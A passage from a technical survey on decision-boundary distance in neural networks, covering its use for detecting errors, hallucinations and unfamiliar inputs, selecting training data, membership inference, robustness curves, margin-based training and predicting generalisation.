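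Distance outperforms softmax on CIFAR-10 even without the special training. For WideResNet-28 with ordinary training, Yan and Weng report 92.6% for distance and 89.8% for softmax. Every method did worse among predictions with high softmax scores, but distance declined less. This supports the 2019 claim that distance can catch confident mistakes.

Catching nearly all the mistakes still means rejecting many correct answers. To catch 95% of WideResNet-28's mistakes on CIFAR-10 using the distance score, a user would have to reject 13.7% of its correct answers. Because the network was 97.6% accurate, about six of every seven rejected answers would have been right. With softmax, the share of correct answers rejected averaged 33.8% but varied widely between runs. On ImageNet, softmax did better, rejecting 47.4% of correct answers compared with 53.1% for distance.

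Precise distances were unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, the FAB attack achieved 96.3% at 18 images per second, while Yan and Weng's fastest method achieved 95.7% at 825, almost as fast as softmax. That method takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, measures how the scores change, and extrapolates linearly to the first tie. This is a version of the first-order estimate. Its errors matter less here than in measuring robustness, because an error that scales every distance by the same factor doesn't change their order.

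Moving the boundary farther away doesn't necessarily make mistakes easier to detect. In one test on ResNet-18, adversarial training increased the median distance nearly fourfold for correct answers and threefold for mistakes, but the AUROC for detecting mistakes stayed at about 82% to 83%. On WideResNet-28, however, adversarial training raised the AUROC from 92.6% to 95.5%, close to the 95.9% reached with Radius Aware Training.

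Other distances may not work as well. *ShiftGuard* (2026) found that a simple distance from an image's features to the class centres was no better than confidence scores at detecting errors.

### Wrong answers from language models

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word), so each step is a classification with very many classes. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses boundary distance to detect wrong answers from such models. Text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the paper measures the distance from the features entering the model's last layer to the boundaries with other tokens. The linear formula gives a lower limit on each of these distances.

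At each step they averaged the distances for the highest-scoring alternatives and divided by the features' distance from an estimated average, then averaged the results over the whole answer. Wrong answers tended to be closer to the boundaries. On three sets of reasoning questions and two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the AUROC was between 69% and 78%. This was 3 to 11 points higher than for perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer is under the model, and 1 to 4.5 points higher than for the best of ten existing methods in each case.

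On one set of questions, using only the highest-scoring alternative gave 68.6%, compared with 69.2% for the top 1,000, so most of the information came from the first alternative. The calculation added less than a millisecond per token. Liu and colleagues say the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long. Even at 78%, more than a fifth of pairs of right and wrong answers would be in the wrong order.

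### Inputs unlike the training data

A large distance can be misleading when an input is nothing like the training data. An impossible tumour at (100, 100), far outside both ten-point scales, would lie 132 from the tumour classifier's boundary, compared with 4 for the ordinary tumour at (4, 2). The distance from a linear model's boundary can grow without limit as the input moves away from the data, even though there are no training points there to support the model's answer.

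*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* examines this problem for images of things the network was not trained to recognise. Its method, fDBD, measures the distance to the decision boundaries in the last layer's features. Unfamiliar images were closer to the boundaries on average, but for both familiar and unfamiliar images, the distance grew as the features moved away from the average of the training features. An unfamiliar image whose features were far from that average could therefore be the same distance from the boundaries as a typical familiar image.

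The solution is to divide each boundary distance by the distance from the training average. If the boundaries are flat and pass through the average, moving twice as far from it in the same direction doubles the distance to every boundary. Division cancels this effect and leaves a score that depends only on direction. In tests with an ImageNet classifier and four sets of unfamiliar images, these were the average AUROC figures:

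| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance from the training average alone | 51.8% |
| Softmax | 82.0% |
| Boundary distance | 86.5% |
| Boundary distance divided by distance from the average | 89.3% |

Both boundary scores average the distances to all the other classes. Using only the distance to the nearest boundary gave worse results, so the closest flip point is not the best choice for this task. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, the method wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 67% for softmax.

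Yousefzadeh and O'Leary had suggested another way to find unusual data. They expected mislabelled examples, or members of poorly represented groups, to be training points that the network misclassifies and that lie far from the boundary. They did not test this, and it would fail for a network that classifies its whole training set correctly, as their MNIST networks did, because there would be no mistakes to examine.

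### Choosing training examples by distance

Training examples near the boundary should matter most, because moving the boundary slightly would change their class. To test this, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ranked MNIST training images by their distance from NET1's boundary and trained new networks on subsets of 9,463 images:

| Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest to the boundary (within 0.75) | 97.9% |
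| Random, average of 50 trials | 96.2% |
| Farthest from the boundary | 90.6% |

The order was the same for subsets of other sizes. A network trained on about 16,000 images chosen by distance classified the entire training set correctly, while one trained on a random subset of that size classified 98.8% of it correctly.

It is unclear how many images they ranked. They write that they used the first half of the training set (30,000 images), but they call the 9,463 nearest images "about 15%" of the training set. That is 32% of the first half and 16% of the full 60,000. The simplest explanation is that they ranked the first half and gave the percentage for the whole set. In that case the perfect score probably also refers to the first half, since NET1 was trained on that half and misclassified 2.4% of the other images.

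If this reading is right, the result is impressive. NET1 reached 97.98% test accuracy when trained on 30,000 images, and less than a third of them were enough for 97.9%. But ranking the images requires a network already trained on all of them, so the method cannot save time on the first training run. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggested the method for models that need to be retrained often as new data arrive.

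Later research has used the same idea to build coresets, small subsets that can replace a full training set. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag et al., 2025) describes a method that keeps the examples with the smallest DeepFool distances. According to the paper, this method often does better than methods that ignore the boundary, but it can require a lot of computation and be sensitive to DeepFool's settings. Random selection remains competitive on large, varied datasets because a random subset already covers much of the data, though it tends to do worse when more than 90% of the examples are removed.

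Keeping only the examples nearest the boundary can leave parts of the data unrepresented. A 2024 method described in *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) avoids this by sorting examples into bands by distance and sampling across the bands. It estimates distance roughly, by counting the attack steps needed to change an example's class. Which examples to keep also depends on the goal. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) selects easy examples, those with small input gradients during training, to encourage a smoother boundary and better resistance to attacks.

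Active learning is a harder test because most of the examples have no labels yet. The model trains on a few labelled examples, chooses others for a person to label, and trains again. Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025), in *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, compared ways of choosing them. Their measure is roughly the average test accuracy over all the rounds:

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
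|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 80.8% | 72.0% | 37.1% |
| Smallest DeepFool distance | 83.6% | 71.6% | 36.6% |
| Smallest DeepFool distance, plus one adversarial example each | 85.5% | 75.3% | 37.7% |
| Random choice, plus up to ten adversarial examples each | 84.1% | 76.4% | 38.8% |

Choosing the nearest examples helped on MNIST, as in 2019, but did slightly worse than random choice on the other two datasets. This is possibly because the distances came from a network trained on few examples, and its boundary was still far from its final position. The 2019 ranking used a network that had already learned every label.

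### Adding boundary points to the training data

The adversarial examples in the last two rows of that comparison are altered images that lie just across the boundary but keep the original image's label. Adding them to randomly chosen images improved the results on all three datasets, and on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 it helped much more than choosing images by distance. Spiegelman and colleagues found the examples in the last row with a verifier, which can search the whole neighbourhood of an image, whereas a simple gradient attack searches in one direction.

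For each MNIST training image that a network had misclassified, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary added the closest flip point to the full training set, labeled with the image's correct class. Retraining on the larger set should move the boundary so that the flip point, and perhaps the misclassified image, ends up on the correct side. After retraining, test accuracy rose from 98.2% to 98.6%.

The improvement amounts to about 40 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give one accuracy for each network and do not say how much it varies between training runs, so some of the gain may be due to chance. They also did not try adding other altered copies of the same images, so the gain may have come from training on more examples of difficult digits, whether or not those examples were exactly on the boundary.

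### Revealing what a model was trained on

Training tends to push the boundary away from the training examples, so the distance can also reveal whether a particular example was one of them. Using a model to find this out is called membership inference. For example, if a hospital trained a model to recognise types of cancer, an outsider might learn that a certain person's records were in the training data.

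The simplest membership inference attack guesses that every correctly classified example was in the training set. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found that an attack based on distance to the decision boundary consistently did better. The distance attack also did at least as well as one that uses all the model's confidence scores, even though it needs only the predicted class.

Training and test examples can lie at nearly the same distance from the boundary. In the breast cancer network, the average distance for correctly classified examples was 0.106 in the training set and 0.103 in the test set, a difference that would give little help to an attacker trying to identify training examples. *ImpMIA* (2025) found that examples very close to the boundary were more likely to be from outside the training set, while the training examples it could identify most confidently were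 only slightly farther away.

Examples also differ in difficulty, and an easy one may be far from the boundary even if the model never trained on it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, give this as a reason that the shortest distance separates training examples from others poorly. In their attack, the attacker trains other models to learn what distances to expect, and then needs only about 10 to 50 queries to the target model for each example.

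An explanation can reduce this to one query. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) attacks services that return an explanation with each prediction, such as a counterfactual or a simple linear model of the network's behaviour near the input. It estimates the boundary distance from the explanation and reaches attack success rates of up to 95%.

The attacker first needs about 30 to 100 examples known to be in or out of the training data. The attacker uses them to set the threshold and to learn whether training examples fall on the near or far side of it, which can depend on how the service generates its counterfactuals. A service that returned the closest flip point with every prediction could therefore reveal information about the people in its training data.

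## Robustness and margins over a whole dataset

To compare two classifiers, we need the boundary distances of many inputs. The usual summary is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right and that lie farther than a chosen radius from the boundary. Plotting robust accuracy against the radius gives a robustness curve. The curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, where the radius is zero, and never rises as the radius grows.

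### From distances to a curve

Suppose a classifier sorts ten inputs and gets one wrong. The other nine lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.1 from the boundary. Five of them are farther than 0.5 from it, so robust accuracy at that radius is 50%. At a radius of 1.0 it is 30%. The mean of the nine distances is 0.844.

Now suppose another classifier also gets one input wrong, but all nine of its correct inputs lie exactly 0.844 from the boundary:

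| Radius | Robust accuracy, varied distances | Robust accuracy, equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 30% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 10% | 0% |

The two classifiers have the same accuracy and the same mean distance, but which one is safer depends on how large a change we expect. The area under the curve is also the same for both, at 0.76. Each correct input adds a strip one tenth high and as wide as the input's distance, so the area equals the ordinary accuracy times the mean distance.

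Most published comparisons give robust accuracy at a single radius. RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant image classifiers, uses an l-infinity radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which allows every colour value to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of networks depends heavily on the radius. When they varied the l2 radius on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places. When they varied the l-infinity radius on ImageNet, all ten networks moved at least two places.

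They propose ranking each defence by how far its whole curve lies below the best robust accuracy any defence reaches at each radius. This avoids having to choose a radius, but a single number still loses information. For example, the two classifiers in the table would tie if the ranking weighted every radius equally.

### Why attacks make the curve too high

An attack can only overestimate a distance, so a curve built from attack results never lies below the true curve. If an attack overestimated all nine of the varied distances by 20%, robust accuracy would appear to be 60% at a radius of 0.5 and 40% at 1.0, both 10 points too high. Proven lower limits on the distances give a curve that is never too high, and the true curve lies between the two.

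The error can be large even when researchers run many attacks. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) measured a robust accuracy of 47.18% at 8/255 for one of their CIFAR-10 networks. They ran 320 attacks on each image, but 310 were designed against other networks, and all were versions of PGD. An early copy of the RobustBench ranking lists their method with the same ordinary accuracy, 84.36%, but a robust accuracy of 41.44% under AutoAttack. Four other published defences in that ranking scored below 2%.

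### Worst-case changes and random changes

Robust accuracy counts an input as a failure if any change within the radius can flip it, however unlikely that change is. Random changes of the same length are far less likely to flip it. Near a flat boundary, only the component of a change along the flip direction moves the input closer to the boundary. In $n$ dimensions, a random change of length $L$ typically has a component of about $L/\sqrt{n}$ along any given direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and $\sqrt{3072}$ is about 55, so a random change must be about 55 times as long as the boundary distance for its typical component along the flip direction to cover that distance, and half of all random changes move the image away from the boundary.

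For CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, the DDN attack found an average l2 distance of about 0.15. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that length alters each colour value by about 0.7 of a brightness step, which is too small to see. Random noise would need a standard deviation of about 38 steps per value to cross a flat boundary at the same distance 16% of the time, and that much noise would make the picture visibly grainy.

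Real boundaries are curved, and Paiton and colleagues found them close to each image in 50 perpendicular directions. With ordinary training, the changes needed to reach the boundary were still hard to see at the 50th direction, while with adversarial training they became noticeable at about the 20th. But the input space has 3,072 perpendicular directions, so on average only 1.6% of a random change's squared length, or about 13% of its length, falls within the space spanned by those 50. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well even when almost every image is close to a boundary.

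### Why robustness in one norm may not carry over

For linear scores, the distance is the score gap divided by the dual norm of the weight difference, so the way the weights are distributed affects each norm differently. Take an image with 3,072 values, a score gap of 1, and a weight difference of l2 length 1:

| Weight difference | l1 distance | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
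| All on one value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread evenly over all values | 55 | 1 | 0.018 |

The l2 distances are equal, but the model with evenly spread weights is 55 times as robust under l1 and only 1/55 as robust under l-infinity. Measuring or training for robustness under one norm therefore does not establish robustness under the others.

A guarantee in one norm implies one in another, but often a very weak one. An l-infinity distance of 8/255, or about 0.031, guarantees an l2 distance of only 0.031, because an l2 change could alter only one colour value. Yet some changes within that l-infinity radius have an l2 length of 1.74.

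Networks built for l-infinity or l2 robustness can also be vulnerable to changes in a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests CIFAR-10 networks against attacks that can change any 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Under the strongest attacks, one network built for l-infinity robustness and another built for l2 robustness each kept less than 10% accuracy, while a network trained against changes to a few pixels kept about a third. The networks also differ in design, so the gap may not be due to training alone.

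### Training with an estimated distance

Standard training minimises a loss based on the softmax scores and puts no direct value on distance. Elsayed and colleagues added a loss that does. For a training example with correct class $y$ and a rival class $j$, it is

$$\max\left(0,\ \gamma + \frac{s_j(x) - s_y(x)}{\|\nabla s_j(x) - \nabla s_y(x)\|_*}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance they want to achieve. The fraction is the first-order estimate of the distance, with a minus sign if the example is on the correct side of the tie. A correctly classified example at an estimated distance $d$ therefore adds $\gamma - d$ to the loss, or nothing if $d$ is at least $\gamma$. A misclassified one adds $\gamma + d$, since it has to reach the boundary and then travel a further $\gamma$ beyond it. The same loss can apply to a hidden layer if we replace $x$ with that layer's outputs.

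The loss helped most when the training data were mislabelled or scarce. With 80% of the MNIST training labels replaced at random, it raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.4%. With only 68 training images, it raised accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points. With the full, correctly labelled training set, the networks reached 99.4% with or without it.

Robustness also seemed to improve. On ImageNet, accuracy under a one-step gradient attack of size 0.1 rose from 33% to 44%. But Elsayed and colleagues tested only this attack and a version that repeats the step, and both are weak by later standards. Ding and colleagues judged that methods based on first-order estimates had not achieved strong robustness, because estimates from the input alone often misplace the boundary.

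### What a fixed training radius does to the distance

For each example, adversarial training searches for the most damaging change within a fixed radius and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. It does not estimate the example's distance to the decision boundary, and its updates can move the boundary in the wrong direction.

Suppose the correct class leads by $1 - r$ at distance $r$ along the shortest path to the boundary, so the boundary is at distance 1. If the training radius is 2, the search goes past the boundary to a point where the lead is −1. An update that changes the lead to $0.3 - 0.4r$ raises the lead at that point to −0.5, which counts as progress. But the update also moves the boundary closer, from 1 to 0.75.

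Ding and colleagues worked out when this can happen. If the training radius equals an example's distance from the boundary, reducing the worst loss within that radius increases the distance. If the radius is smaller, reducing that loss raises a lower bound on the distance. If the radius is larger, reducing the loss raises only an upper bound, and the distance may shrink. A single radius for the whole dataset is too large for some examples and too small for others.

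Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training gives each example its own perturbation radius. It runs a PGD attack, uses bisection along the attack's direction to find the decision boundary, and reduces the loss at that point. Once an example's distance to the boundary exceeds a chosen limit, the method stops pushing the boundary away from it. It uses ordinary training for misclassified examples, because their distance to a correct answer should not increase.

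Ding and colleagues tracked the l2 distances of 500 CIFAR-10 training images from the decision boundary. After adversarial training with a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Training with the fixed radius had moved the boundary further from images that were already easy and left many of the hard ones close to it.

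MMA training was also less sensitive to its settings. With a fixed l-infinity radius of 24/255, adversarial training produced a network with 10.9% accuracy on unperturbed images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Increasing the radius gradually during training raised this accuracy to 58.4%. MMA training with a limit of 32/255 reached 84.4%, because it did not have to reach the limit on images where that was unrealistic.

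### Differentiating the distance itself

Training could increase the distance directly if we knew how the distance changes with the network's weights. Although the distance is found by a search, a short formula for this change follows from the condition that the flip direction meets the boundary at a right angle.

Let $g(x, \theta)$ be the lead of the correct class for a network with weights $\theta$, let $\hat{x}$ be the closest flip point, and let $R = \|\hat{x} - x\|_2$. If the weights change by a small amount $d\theta$, the flip point moves by some $d\hat{x}$. The lead at the new flip point must still be zero, so

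$$\nabla_x g \cdot d\hat{x} + \nabla_\theta g \cdot d\theta = 0.$$

Only the part of the movement that points directly away from the input changes the distance:

$$dR = \frac{\hat{x} - x}{R} \cdot d\hat{x}.$$

Because the flip direction is opposite to the gradient of the lead at the flip point, we can replace $(\hat{x} - x)/R$ with $-\nabla_x g / \|\nabla_x g\|_2$. Combining this with the first equation gives

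$$dR = -\frac{\nabla_x g \cdot d\hat{x}}{\|\nabla_x g\|_2} = \frac{\nabla_\theta g \cdot d\theta}{\|\nabla_x g\|_2},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\nabla_\theta R = \frac{\nabla_\theta g(\hat{x}, \theta)}{\|\nabla_x g(\hat{x}, \theta)\|_2}.$$

A parameter update that raises the lead at the flip point moves the boundary away from the input, and moves it farther where the lead changes more slowly with the input. Once a search has found the flip point, backpropagation gives the gradients of the lead with respect to the parameters and the input.

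The tumour example confirms the formula. The benign lead is 4 − 0.3 × size − 0.4 × irregularity, and the closest flip point to (4, 2) is (6.4, 5.2). As the coefficient 0.3 increases, the lead at the flip point falls at a rate of 6.4. The slope of the lead is 0.5, so the distance shrinks at a rate of 6.4/0.5 = 12.8. Differentiating the linear distance formula gives the same answer.

To save computation, Elsayed and colleagues treated the slope in their loss as a constant when they updated the weights. In the tumour example, this shortcut gives a rate of 4/0.5 = 8 and misses more than a third of the effect, because it uses the tumour's own size instead of the size at the flip point. On MNIST, however, they found that it made little difference to accuracy.

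Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, proved the formula for other norms, including l-infinity, with the dual norm in the denominator. The formula requires the lead to be differentiable at the flip point. If the search has found only a local minimum, the formula still describes how that part of the boundary moves. Ding and colleagues had earlier derived an equivalent result for smooth norms such as l2, although their printed formula lacks a minus sign. In training, they ignored the factor that depends on the slope.

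Xu and colleagues used the formula to track how the boundary moved during a single update of adversarial training. The boundary moved closer to about 29% of the correctly classified images within 8/255 of it, even though the update was computed on those same images. They saw this both in an ordinarily trained network and in one that had already had some adversarial training.

DyART trains a network by minimising a loss that falls as an image's distance from the decision boundary grows. The loss falls fastest near the boundary, so training prioritises the images there, and images beyond a cut-off distance add nothing. To speed up the search for the nearest boundary point, DyART replaces the highest score among the other classes with a smooth approximation that is never lower, so the approximate boundary is never farther from the image than the real one. When applied to the network with ordinary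 training, DyART moved the boundary closer to 15.3% of the images within 4/255 of it, compared with 29.2% for standard adversarial training.

The priority may have been weaker than this description suggests. The loss is proportional to $e^{-\alpha R}$, and Xu and colleagues used $\alpha = 3$ and a cut-off of 16/255 on CIFAR-10. If both settings use the same scale for pixel values, an image at the cut-off gets 83% of the weight of an image on the boundary.

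### How much these methods gained

Xu and colleagues trained the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested each network with AutoAttack. One of these methods, TRADES, uses separate terms for accuracy and robustness so users can set the balance between them.

| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.7% | 71.2% | 53.2% | 16.1% |
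| TRADES | 82.9% | 70.7% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| MMA training | 83.2% | 64.4% | 44.0% | 13.8% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 71.7% | 54.7% | 20.8% |

The curves for standard adversarial training and TRADES cross between 4/255 and 8/255. MMA training did worse than standard adversarial training at every radius here, although it was slightly ahead at 8/255 in the tests by Ding and colleagues. DyART was the best method at 8/255, but only by 0.4 percentage points. When Xu and colleagues added artificially generated images to the training data, DyART's robust accuracy at that radius rose from 54.7% to 63.9%, a far larger difference than the choice of loss made.

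In late 2020, the highest robust accuracy in the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 65.87%. By July 2026 it was 75.28% (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*), reached by a network with an ordinary accuracy of 93.6%. All 98 networks on the list Bunzel analysed date from 2018 to 2024, so the list may not include the newest results.

The leading network combines adversarial training with a later change, described in *MeanSparse* (2024), that inserts a step before each activation function. If a feature is close to its average over the training data, this step replaces it with that average, which blocks small variations that an attack could exploit. It also creates regions where the gradient is zero, which can hinder gradient-based attacks, although AutoAttack includes an attack that needs only the network's outputs.

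Smaller networks are well below that level. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), recent defences tested on WideResNet-34-10 keep about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Much of the 25-point difference probably comes from network size and the amount of training data.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Bunzel compared the ordinary accuracy of robust networks with that of networks of the same or a similar architecture without adversarial training:

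| Data and radius | Robust networks | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |

Of the 184 robust networks with a suitable counterpart, only two were more accurate than their counterpart, each by about 0.4 points. For about half of the networks, Bunzel had no figure for the exact architecture and used one for a related architecture. Leaving these networks out reduces the average accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 from 17.5 to 14.0 points but hardly affects the other results.

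Perfect robust accuracy may also be the wrong goal. In a small study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people classified CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack and got about 90% right. Most of the images they got wrong no longer matched their original labels, so a classifier that changed its answer on them would not necessarily be making a mistake. The decision boundary should therefore lie within 8/255 of some images.

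The paper also extrapolates from existing training methods and predicts that their robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. This estimate assumes 2024 methods, so better algorithms could reduce it.

### Three margins and the generalisation gap

In a support vector machine, a large margin is associated with good performance on new data. Researchers have studied whether this also holds for deep networks. They use the output margin, the input margin (the boundary distance) and hidden margins, which are distances to the boundary measured in the outputs of a hidden layer. They compare these margins with the generalisation gap, which is a network's accuracy on training data minus its accuracy on test data.

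Hidden margins depend on an arbitrary scale. If we multiply one layer's outputs by ten in a ReLU network and divide the next layer's weights by ten, every prediction stays the same, but the hidden margin at that layer becomes ten times as large. To compare networks, researchers therefore adjust each hidden margin for how much the layer's features vary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* points out that input margins do not need this adjustment, because networks trained on the same data share the same inputs.

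In 2019 Yiding Jiang and three of the researchers who proposed the large-margin loss used hidden margins to predict the generalisation gap. For each of many trained networks, they used the first-order formula to estimate the training examples' margins at three evenly spaced layers. They then summarised each network's margin distribution and fitted a linear regression to predict the gap from these summaries. Using the whole distribution avoids the problem in the ten-input example, where two very different sets of distances have the same mean.

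This work led to a wider search for measures that predict generalisation. A 2020 competition, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, provided 550 trained image classifiers in eight groups. Entrants had to rank the networks within each group by generalisation gap, without seeing any test data. All the networks had a training loss close to zero, so this was almost the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

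### Input margins in directions that matter

In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Coenraad Mouton and colleagues used the competition's networks to compare input and hidden margins. They averaged each network's margins over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images and checked whether networks with larger averages had higher test accuracy. They compared the ranking by margin with the ranking by accuracy using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if opposite.

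Ordinary input margins predicted test accuracy poorly, with an average correlation of 0.24. If there are no ties, this means the network with the larger margin had the higher test accuracy in about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was negative in two of the eight groups.

Mouton and colleagues then restricted the search for the boundary to directions in which the training images vary most. They found these directions with principal component analysis, which looks for the direction of greatest variation, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. They kept only the first three to eight components. If the rows of a matrix $P$ are these directions, the first-order estimate of the constrained margin is

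$$\frac{s_i(x) - s_j(x)}{\|P\,(\nabla s_i(x) - \nabla s_j(x))\|_2}.$$

The formula ignores any part of the gradient outside the chosen directions. In the tumour example, if only size varied, the constrained margin at (4, 2) would be 2/0.3, or about 6.7, instead of 4. For the networks, Mouton and colleagues repeated the estimate in small steps, as DeepFool does, until they were close to the boundary. These were the correlations:

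| Data | Type of network | Constrained input margin | Ordinary input margin | Hidden margin, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional (VGG) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| SVHN | convolutional (NiN) | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | fully convolutional | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10, without it | fully convolutional | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Oxford Flowers | convolutional (NiN) | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
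| Oxford Pets | convolutional (NiN) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Fashion MNIST | convolutional (VGG) | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | convolutional (NiN) | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Average | | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Constrained margins ordered about 83% of pairs correctly, compared with about 75% for first-layer hidden margins. Averaging the hidden margins over all layers lowered their correlation to 0.42, so results with hidden margins depend on the layers used. Mouton and colleagues developed their method on only the first four groups, and it did well on three of the other four, so they probably had not just tuned it to the data.

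The results depend on which directions are used. When Mouton and colleagues used groups of ten components that explained less and less of the variation, the correlation fell, and on the first CIFAR-10 group it became negative. The average distance to the boundary also fell quickly after the first few groups of components. They suggest that part of the vulnerability to adversarial attacks comes from the 100th to the 1,000th components, along which the images vary little but the boundary is close.

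Constrained margins predict accuracy less well when the networks being compared have different depths. In the first CIFAR-10 group, margin and accuracy were clearly related among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but the relation differed between the two depths. Constrained margins also predicted accuracy poorly on one of the CINIC-10 groups, and Mouton and colleagues could not trace this to any one training setting.

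For ordinary input margins, the first-order estimate predicted test accuracy better than DeepFool's repeated search did, even though DeepFool comes closer to finding a real boundary point. This also suggests that the true input margin does not determine generalisation, because if it did, measuring it more accurately should not make the predictions worse.

### How can accurate networks have tiny margins?

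A CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, listed in the early RobustBench ranking, classifies 94.78% of test images correctly, but AutoAttack can change its prediction on every one of those images within an l2 distance of 0.5. Two photographs of different ships differ by far more than 0.5. It seems strange that new photographs so rarely land on the wrong side of a boundary that passes so close to all of those images.

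Part of the answer is that the flip direction is the worst case. A new photograph differs from the training photographs in many ways, but there is no particular reason for the difference to lie along that direction. A short distance to the boundary in the flip direction therefore doesn't mean that a typical new image will cross it.

The data may also leave some directions unused. For example, the pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are black in every training example, so training gives the network no information about how it should respond to them. Suppose a simpler model has two features, $a$ and $b$, and its score gap is $a + 10b$. If $b$ is zero in all the data and the class depends only on the sign of $a$, the model classifies every example correctly. But an example at $a = 1$ is only 0.0995 from the boundary, because a small change in $b$ closes the gap. Changing the coefficient of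 $b$ from 10 to 0 raises the distance to 1 and leaves accuracy on the data at 100%.

Mouton and colleagues cite evidence for this explanation from David Stutz and colleagues, who used a model that generates realistic images to estimate which inputs belong to each class. They found that most adversarial examples lay outside the set of realistic images of their class. The constrained margins also fit this explanation. In the two-feature model, a search restricted to $a$ gives a distance of 1 regardless of the coefficient of $b$, so the constrained margin does not measure a weakness that never affects the test data.

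Walker and colleagues studied how the gradient should point if a model is to have the largest possible distances. For a linear score gap $w \cdot x + b$, the distance of a correctly classified input is

$$\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|} \leq \|x\| + \frac{|b|}{\|w\|}.$$

If we limit $|b|/\|w\|$, the distance can reach its maximum only when $w$ points in the same direction as $x$. In the two-feature model, the distance is so small because the gradient (1, 10) and the data point (1, 0) are 84 degrees apart. Walker and colleagues prove a similar result for the linear approximation of a network at each training point. They also show that if the data are sparse enough for the model to fit each example independently, limiting the size of the gradient and the constant term during training favours alignment between the gradient and the training point.

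Bunzel's comparison shows that increasing the distances usually lowers accuracy. Unused directions therefore can't be the whole explanation, because increasing the distances would then leave accuracy unchanged, as in the two-feature model. Some of the directions in which networks are sensitive may carry real information about the class. The networks may also be too small to be both accurate and robust, and training with a large radius may require the same answer for images that no longer show the same thing. Researchers still disagree about whether the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable.

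Larger input margins do not necessarily change accuracy. The loss that Elsayed and colleagues proposed raised the average estimated input margin of CIFAR-10 test images by about 40%, but test accuracy was about 90% with or without it. In 2026 Paiton and colleagues compared networks that differed in test accuracy and found similar curvature at the decision boundary.

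## Using the flip direction to explain and audit a model

The flip direction is the vector from an input to its closest flip point, so it shows which features must change to reach that point on the decision boundary, and by how much. For the tumour at (4, 2), a doctor can use the l2 distance of 4 to judge how stable the benign result is. The flip direction, (2.4, 3.2), also shows that the classifier would be undecided if size rose by 2.4 and irregularity by 3.2.

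A constrained flip point is one reached by changing only chosen features. Changing irregularity alone can bring the tumour to the boundary, but changing size alone cannot, because size would have to reach about 10.7 on a ten-point scale.

### Explaining a single decision

*Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* sets out a procedure for explaining one decision. The auditor first finds the closest flip point with every feature free to change, then lets one feature change at a time, and then tries pairs and larger groups, such as all the features measured in months. The auditor only needs to search along a line for a single continuous feature, and can try each value of a categorical one. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs but more than a million subsets, so someone has to decide which subsets matter.

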